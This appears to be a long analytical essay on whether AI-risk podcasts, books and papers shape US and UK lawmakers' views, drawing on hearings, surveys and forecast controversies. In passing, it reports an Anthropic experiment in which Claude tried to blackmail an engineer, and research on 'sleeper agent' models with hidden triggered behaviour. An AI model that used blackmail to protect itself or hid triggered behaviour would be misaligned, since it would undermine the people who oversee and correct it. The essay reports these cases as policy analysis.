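Torres was speaking to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and most of the hearing was about beating China. But Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found that members understood the dangers of AI to a degree that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected what they heard had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

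Several members showed where their concerns came from. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. He also raised research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, tried to reassure him, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told another witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony had made clear superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She then asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its own systems.

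Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said came from The Matrix and displayed a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about building a bunker before releasing AGI. This was the closest anyone at the hearing came to reading an executive's podcast remarks back to a witness, but Sutskever had made the remark privately to colleagues, and journalists had reported it. Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

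In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz goes through the hearing member by member and mentions no podcast or online video about AI risk. He worked from the recording and summarised much of it, so he may have left out a passing reference. Still, an interview that had impressed several members would probably show up somewhere in so long an account.

One question does resemble what Kokotajlo had told Douthat six weeks earlier. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked about the strategic surprise this might cause. Automated research is the turning point of *AI 2027*. Nothing shows where Moran got the argument. He or an aide might have heard the interview, but either could just as easily have read *AI 2027* or talked to someone at an AI company.

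Members could have made more use of company leaders' public statements. When Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about workers, Clark talked about helping people adapt. Mowshowitz complains that Clark acted as if his own chief executive, Amodei, had not predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A member who had followed Amodei's interviews could have quoted that prediction and asked Clark whether he agreed.

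The absence of podcasts from one hearing is weak evidence that they had no influence, because people may be less willing to name a podcast than a research paper. Suppose podcasts had prompted four of the questions, but members name a podcast only one time in ten. The chance that none would be named is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Across fifty such questions, it would fall to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. So researchers could learn a lot by searching many transcripts, even if members rarely admit to listening. Nobody seems to have done this for podcasts on AI risk.

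### A book that an official held up

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, gave a much clearer citation. At a congressional hearing, he held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and recommended it. He said AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised.

But Sherman already held similar views in 2007, when he called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons in a speech. He described how intelligent computers could help create still more intelligent ones, and mentioned experts who had told a House committee to expect a machine smarter than people in roughly 25 years. The book gave him something to show his colleagues, and may have sharpened his argument or made his interest more urgent. But it can't have given him the basic idea, which he had explained eighteen years before it was published.

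People who campaign on AI risk were surprised to learn about the speech. Some regretted that they had avoided politics for years and so had not found a congressman who already agreed with them. If they had known only about the hearing, they could easily have concluded that the book had persuaded Sherman. The same mistake is possible with podcasts, because an official who quotes Christiano approvingly may have been looking for an expert to support an existing view.

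### Bores on The Ezra Klein Show

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws in any large state, before he appeared on The Ezra Klein Show on 21 April 2026. By then the law had passed and he was running for Congress. Klein invited him largely because of what he had already done.

The other reason was the money spent against him. Klein (2026), *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?*, explains that Leading the Future had run advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, though the fund's donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Klein concludes that the fund's real objection was to legislators who regulate AI. Bores said its backers wanted to hurt him so badly that other politicians would avoid the subject.

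Bores traces his politics to picket lines he stood on as a child and to a degree in industrial and labour relations, and he also worked at Palantir for five years. None of this suggests that podcasts shaped his views. Klein's interview with him could still have influenced other people, since many Democratic policy insiders follow Klein. They could listen for over an hour and a half to a legislator who had passed an AI law, and Klein thought his ideas, such as an AI dividend, made sense and deserved discussion.

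The episode could also have discouraged legislators. A state legislator who learned from Klein that an AI bill might bring millions of dollars in attack ads might have decided to work on housing instead. Others might have become angry enough to support Bores. A poll of legislators before and after the episode could have distinguished these reactions, but the election result can't, because voters also saw the ads and heard about many other subjects.

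The AI dividend proposal would be easier to trace. If researchers found it in bills or speeches after April, they could check whether the sponsors had copied details from Bores and whether their staff had been in contact with him. If a legislator called Bores after hearing him on Klein's show, that would be a rare documented example of an interview leading to policy work.

### British ministers and AI company heads

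Outside the United States, the evidence is mostly about meetings. Documents that Transformer reported on in June 2025 show that British prime minister Keir Starmer and his technology secretary Peter Kyle had met many people from the AI industry in the preceding months. Kyle had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

A minister who can question Hassabis in person has less need to listen to Patel interview him. If Kyle later repeated one of Hassabis's arguments, the meeting would be a more obvious source than a podcast. But the documents show only that Kyle had access to these people. He may have prepared for the meetings by listening to their interviews, or asked an official to listen to them. Meeting notes and briefing papers would show much more than a list of names.

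### Documented and inferred links

The American cases differ in what is known about each possible link.

| Case | Heard an episode | Cited one | Repeated its argument | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and Kokotajlo's interview | No, he read the paper | Only to say he had not listened | Yes, about China, but the paper also made it | No known action |
| The commission and Aschenbrenner's interview | Unknown | No known citation | Yes, but the essay also made it | Proposed a programme, with no proven link |
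| House hearing, June 2025 | Unknown | None in Mowshowitz's account | Possibly, in Moran's question | No known action |
| Sherman | Unknown | No, he cited a book | He had made a similar one in 2007 | No known action |
| Bores | He was the guest | Not applicable | Not applicable | His law came first |

In three of the five cases, officials named a text. Vance named the paper, Dunn the research and Sherman the book. No official in the five cases named a podcast or video as the source of a belief about AI risk. The commission's proposal and Moran's question may be linked to interviews, but those links are inferred. None of the cases documents an official hearing an episode and then changing a policy.

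Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they are not a random sample. They became public because somebody spoke at a hearing, published a report or went on a show. An aide who listens to Patel and then rewrites a paragraph of a bill would leave no public trace. Officials may also prefer to say they have read something, because it sounds more serious. But Vance had no obvious reason to hide having listened, and was talking to the host of the podcast he had missed.

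### Records that would settle it

The commission's drafts would be a good place to start. If a draft from before June 2024 already included the Manhattan Project proposal, neither the essay nor the interview can have inspired it. If the proposal first appeared later, the notes and emails around that draft might show who suggested it and what they had been reading. Commissioners could also say whether they had read or heard Aschenbrenner.

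Researchers could search congressional hearing transcripts and floor speeches for the names of shows, hosts and regular guests, and count mentions of research papers, books and news articles for comparison. They should then ask the staff who drafted each question where it came from, ideally within a few weeks. The staff's briefing memos would be better evidence, because they were written before anyone wanted to claim credit. A memo that quoted an interview would show that the interview had reached the office, and comparing the final question with an earlier draft would show whether the interview had changed it.

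Hosts could collect some of this evidence. Douthat learned in a few seconds, without asking, that Vance had read the paper and skipped the podcast. Klein, Patel and the All-In hosts could ask every official they interview what last changed their mind about AI, and whether they read it, heard it or were told it by someone they knew.

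## Which arguments spread and how the format alters them

It is easier to count the ideas officials repeat in public than to learn where they first heard them, which few could say exactly. In January 2026 an analyst tried to make such a count for every member of Congress. Members of both parties often talked about competition with China, and very few seemed to take human-level AI seriously.

### What members of Congress say

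The analyst paid a few hundred dollars to have language models do the work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only motive.

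Claude found no substantial statement by 151 members. Only about 20 of the others seemed to take AGI seriously, and roughly a third of those mainly feared that China would win. Most of the members who worried most about extinction were Democrats, while the most conservative members were the most likely to focus only on China.

Some of the evidence was thin. The analyst put Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, among the 20 but quoted only his remark that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which people can believe without expecting AGI. The only evidence listed for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, was a podcast he did with Yudkowsky in 2023. The podcast shows that he heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction from its best-known advocate, but not that he accepted it. On the China scale, a member who never mentions China also gets the same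 zero as one who rejects the whole idea of a race.

The analyst checked the published quotations and some of the scores, and warned that the scores were noisy. The models that scored the speeches may also be biased. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question. Nobody knows whether a model's answer to that question is related to how it scores speeches that express worry about AI. A simple check would be to have several models and some people score the same speeches.

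In June a journalist, Anusha Mathur, sorted members of Congress by hand according to their views on AI. Her NOTUS article, *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, explains that she found enough material to label 256 of them critical, positive or mixed, and then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Anxious press officers for Democrats objected to "critical", and she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that AI might lead to a revolution but sent her a statement that also praised innovation. A model given only his roundtable remarks would have missed that praise, which was part of his view, or at least part of what his office wanted people to see.

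Mathur classified nearly 70% of Republicans as positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats as critical. The January analysis had found no party divide over AGI, but the results are compatible, since a member can both welcome AI and expect it to match people soon. Mathur also repeatedly heard Republicans say that America had to keep pace with China.

By November far more members of Congress were talking about catastrophe. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 representatives (28%) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded everyone first, and Amram then checked nearly every senator but fewer representatives.

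A rise from about 20 members to 162 overstates the change, because catastrophic risk is a broader subject than AGI, Amram used a different grading scheme, and an election came in between. But the real rise was probably still large. After Coxon's resignation in September, dozens of members called for action, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a plan from two leading progressives that included a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. This timing is consistent with the view that members follow the headlines.

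Members kept making the argument about China but began to combine it with the argument about loss of control. Mark Beall had already combined the two in his written testimony for the June 2025 hearing. He told the House committee on China that America was in two races, one the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage and the other "humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall, 2025). In September 2026 Ro Khanna, by then the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI that neither country wins if people lose control of AI, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). A hearing the week before had examined whether the two countries could make a binding agreement that each could verify.

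This may explain why the China argument is one of the most popular in Congress. A committee on China can hold a hearing about superintelligence if someone presents it as a question about China. The argument's popularity doesn't make it sound, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

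### What experts believe

Field's survey of AI experts gives some idea of how far their views are from those of Congress. The table shows four of the nine statements Field asked about. The last three columns are average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
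| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Of the experts, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, but the combination would be hard to fit into an episode title. Safety researchers, of whom there were only seven judging from the averages, disagreed sharply with the other experts about whether the risks are overstated.

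Field's figures on AGI are probably out of date. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and he surveyed experts before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. None of his nine statements mentioned China, so his survey can't show whether experts accept the argument about China that members of Congress repeat most.

A newer survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. A third expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think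 About Artificial Intelligence* points out that the survey opened on 30 April 2026, right after the news about Mythos. This timing may have raised the numbers. The respondents know more about security than about machine learning, so their answers are better evidence of what elites believe than of what is true. The answers do suggest that worry about losing control was common in these circles months before Coxon resigned.

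### Who gets invited

Listeners who have never seen a survey of expert opinion may judge what experts think from the guests they hear. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of experts believe AI will probably escape human control, but they make up three-fifths of a show's guests. These listeners may conclude that most experts hold this view.

A listener who treats the guests as a fair sample will conclude that 60% of experts hold the view. Listening to more episodes makes the listener more confident without correcting the error. Using the usual margin of error, the listener would put the share of experts between 46% and 74% after 50 guests, and between 56% and 64% after 500.

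To correct the estimate, the listener needs to know how much likelier the show is to invite people with that view. Here they appear three times as often as their numbers would suggest (60% against 20%), and everyone else appears half as often (40% against 80%), so an expert with the view is six times as likely to be a guest. If g is the share of guests who hold the view and k is that ratio, then

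share of experts = (g ÷ k) ÷ (g ÷ k + 1 − g)

With g at 0.6 and k at 6, this gives 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. The answer depends heavily on k, which the listener seldom knows. The share is 33% if k is 3 and 43% if k is 2. It is easier to look for a survey of experts, even one as small as Field's.

The same bias affects averages. If experts with the view put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the others put it at 5%, the average is 26% among guests but 12% among all experts.

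This corrects the count of experts but doesn't address the quality of their arguments. A host may have good reason to invite members of a minority who have thought about a question for years, and a listener can be persuaded by Greenblatt's reasoning without caring how many people share it. But people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to spend years studying the danger, so their expertise doesn't prove that the evidence persuaded them.

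Hosts also choose guests because they turned out to be right. Patel introduced Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, as one of the first people to see how much language models would gain from more computing power and data. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalls first dismissing that idea as magical thinking, then changing his mind as he watched networks grow and improve over several years. This is a good reason to listen to him. But Patel's listeners don't hear from people who were just as confident in other theories and turned out to be wrong, so they may come away thinking that AI's future is easier to predict than it is.

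### What happened to the dates in AI 2027

Forecasts written as stories also have an advantage over duller ones. *AI 2027* describes the future month by month through 2029, with AI companies automating their own research in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that each step was the authors' best guess at what would most likely happen next, and that the scenario "blew up bigger than expected".

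A story can be unlikely as a whole even if its writers choose the most likely next step each time. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The writers could find every step plausible and still expect events to go differently. A reader who remembers one vivid sequence may not realise this.

Early in 2026, newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the forecast in *AI 2027*. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, objected that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared two different statistics. The 2027 in the title was the authors' mode, the most likely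 year. The new dates were medians, the years by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later, spread thinly over many years. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A newspaper that printed the mode one year and the median the next would report a two-year delay, although the forecast had not changed.

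Some of the papers also mistook the default dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's, but they came from his co-author Eli Lifland's estimates. The project said its site had explained this, but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently. It then changed the default to Kokotajlo's figures.

In the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the project's timelines had become slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to the 80,000 Hours interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Comparing that with the scenario's 2027 and concluding that he is a year or two behind schedule repeats the newspapers' mistake. As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether AI research will be automated on the scenario's date.

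The sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project published in 2026, is even easier to misread because the year in its title is a goal rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Without the deal, it arrives in 2030, which is co-author Thomas Larsen's median and later than Kokotajlo expects. The authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Someone who saw only the two titles could easily think the authors had pushed their forecast back by thirteen years.

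Kokotajlo told Lawfare he might regret that almost nothing important happens in his new scenario until America and China reach their deal. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law that does little to change the race. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely, so it should probably come first. A summit makes a better turning point in a story than a series of domestic rules, but an aide who used the scenario as a guide would put off the regulation Kokotajlo thinks should start now.

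### One number for a complicated judgement

A p(doom) compresses a forecast even further, to a single number. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed figures from several well-known people to show that Hubinger's was not unusual. Listeners to long interviews had heard other figures. These numbers are estimates of different things, though they look comparable.

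| Speaker | Estimate | Of what | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | No deadline given |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline given |
| Greenblatt | 35–40% | AI takeover | By 2040 |
| Christiano | 50% | Disaster | If developers go as fast as they can |
| Kokotajlo | About 15% | Total catastrophe | If governments adopt Plan A |

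Kokotajlo looks like one of the optimists here only because his 15% is conditional on governments taking his advice. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. Suppose he put the chance of catastrophe without his plan at 60%, and the chance that governments adopt it at 10%. His overall p(doom) would be 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 60%, or about 56%. A headline with only that figure would omit what an official most needs to know, that he thinks the right policy could reduce the danger from 60% to 15%.

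Listeners may also mistake p(doom) figures for measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios, people inside an AI company may use a 10% p(doom) to say that nobody knows what will happen. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

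The outsiders have a point. If engineers said they had no idea whether a plane would crash, passengers would not find that more reassuring than a 10% chance of a crash. The uncertainty is a reason not to argue about whether the risk is 10% or 15%, but it doesn't make the risk less worrying.

### An interview with an avatar

Patel's conversation with Branwen is an unusual test of whether an argument stays intact when its format changes. They talked in person for several hours in August 2024. To protect his privacy, Branwen had agreed to talk only if Patel published just a transcript. They prepared a transcript of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions, cutting padding and adding links.

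Patel asked to make a video anyway because, as Branwen explains, hardly anyone who watches his podcast would read a transcript instead. Patel tried voice actors, computer-generated images and synthetic voices. He then re-enacted the interview with his friend Chris Painter in Branwen's place, because they had better chemistry, and replaced Painter with an avatar. He told viewers at the start that they were not seeing Branwen's face or hearing his voice, "but these are his words".

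That was fair, since Branwen had helped to prepare the text. But viewers saw a tidier conversation than the one that took place, and Patel was acting when he appeared to react to an answer. They could not hear where Branwen had hesitated, which might have helped them judge how sure he was. Although Patel had disclosed that the episode was staged, some viewers mistook Painter's own voice for an AI voice and complained that it sounded robotic.

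Everyone who mentioned the episode to Branwen had liked it, but when clips appeared on Twitter in mid-2026, most of the comments were extremely negative. Opinion may have changed, as Branwen wonders, but people who bring up an interview with its guest are usually fans, while a clip reaches people who never chose to watch. A clip from the middle also leaves out Patel's explanation at the beginning, so some viewers may have felt tricked.

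The title of Patel's interview with Branwen described him as an anonymous writer who had predicted AI's path on a salary of $12,000 a year. That made Branwen sound interesting but left out his views. Titles do more harm when they make a stronger claim than the guest does, as the title of Klein's interview with Buchanan did.

### Guesses and uncorrected errors

Insiders' remarks can turn into stronger claims as people repeat them. The bunker remark that Krishnamoorthi displayed at the June 2025 hearing came from one scientist, Sutskever. In his testimony for the same hearing, Beall wrote that the people designing these systems "are purchasing remote bunkers to prepare for their release". Some of them may have been, but one scientist talking about a future bunker is much weaker evidence than several people buying them. A member who had just seen Sutskever's words could easily have taken them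 as confirmation of Beall's claim.

Podcast guests also quote from memory. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that China and Russia might fear an American company would use superintelligence to undermine their governments. He thought Amodei had said in a blog post "something to the effect of" planning to do this. The host, Kevin Frazier, moved on without asking which post he meant. Kokotajlo made clear that he was paraphrasing, but a listener who doesn't look up the post might repeat the remark as a former OpenAI researcher's account of what Anthropic intends.

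When somebody does correct a claim, the correction often appears outside the show that aired it. Yglesias answered Vance's claim about bank tellers in his own newsletter, so Douthat's listeners who don't read it may still believe the claim.

Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina (2024), in *Everything We Hear*, argue that the lack of fact-checking and editorial oversight may help podcasts spread misinformation. Their example is Joe Rogan's interview with Robert Malone, a physician who promoted conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They point out that a website can put a warning label or a link next to a false claim, but someone listening on a train would not see it. They suggest playing a short sound, such as an alarm bell, near the claim, and propose experiments on where to put the sound and whether it makes the podcast harder to follow.

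The paper doesn't measure how often podcasts are wrong, so it can't show that they are less accurate than newspapers or hearings. An alarm would also be hard to use in conversations about AI risk because many of the important claims are forecasts. A fact-checker can look up the number of bank tellers but would have no grounds for sounding an alarm over Greenblatt's forecast of 35–40%.

### What a long conversation preserves

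Defenders of long interviews can point out that newspapers made the clearest mistakes about *AI 2027*. They had room for one old date and one new one, and chose two that didn't match. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo had time to say that his new scenario was a proposal, that it could still end in catastrophe, and that he wasn't sure even a decade would be enough to solve alignment. He also told Lawfare what he thought was wrong with it. Coxon, too, was more careful in interviews than in his posts.

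Transcripts let people check what was said and by whom. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) has a full transcript with time stamps, including a section on how people received the scenario. A journalist unsure whose forecast was whose could search it quickly. Lawfare warns that its own transcript is automatic and may contain errors, and the transcript does misspell Larsen's name. That error is harmless, but one that changed "2030" to "2013" or dropped a "not" could mislead readers.

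These advantages help only the people who use them. Someone who stops after ten minutes will miss a qualification the guest makes two hours in, and Branwen's experience suggests that few viewers turn to the transcript. Those viewers may still benefit if a blogger like Mowshowitz reads the whole interview and points out what the clips left out.

### A content analysis that would settle more of this

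*AI as We Describe It* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on another subject, examining how five channels of public discourse present language models in health. The study recorded whether each item told a particular story or discussed a general pattern, which policy themes it raised, and whether it disclosed risks. It used language models for some of this coding, compared the results with human judgements on 100 items, and used a second model to check 500.

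Researchers could start with claims about AI risk whose origin is known, such as a forecast in a paper or a finding in a company's safety report, and follow each one into interviews, clips, news articles, hearings and speeches. Readers who were not told the source of each passage would then judge whether it kept the original number, deadline, conditions and degree of confidence. If interviews kept the conditions 60% of the time and newspapers 40%, about 100 examples from each would probably be enough to detect the difference.

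The researchers should put Field's questions to a show's guests and to a fresh sample of experts. They could then measure k for each show instead of guessing it. Specialists could also check a random sample of each channel's factual claims and note whether anyone corrected the false ones where the original audience would notice.

To find out where arguments start, the researchers would count how often each one appeared each week in podcasts, news and congressional speeches, starting at least a year before Coxon's resignation. They should count the China argument, the loss-of-control argument and the version that joins them separately. If members of Congress began to refer to Beall's two races soon after podcasts did, and before newspapers, the podcasts would be a plausible source. The researchers could then ask the members' staff where the idea came from.
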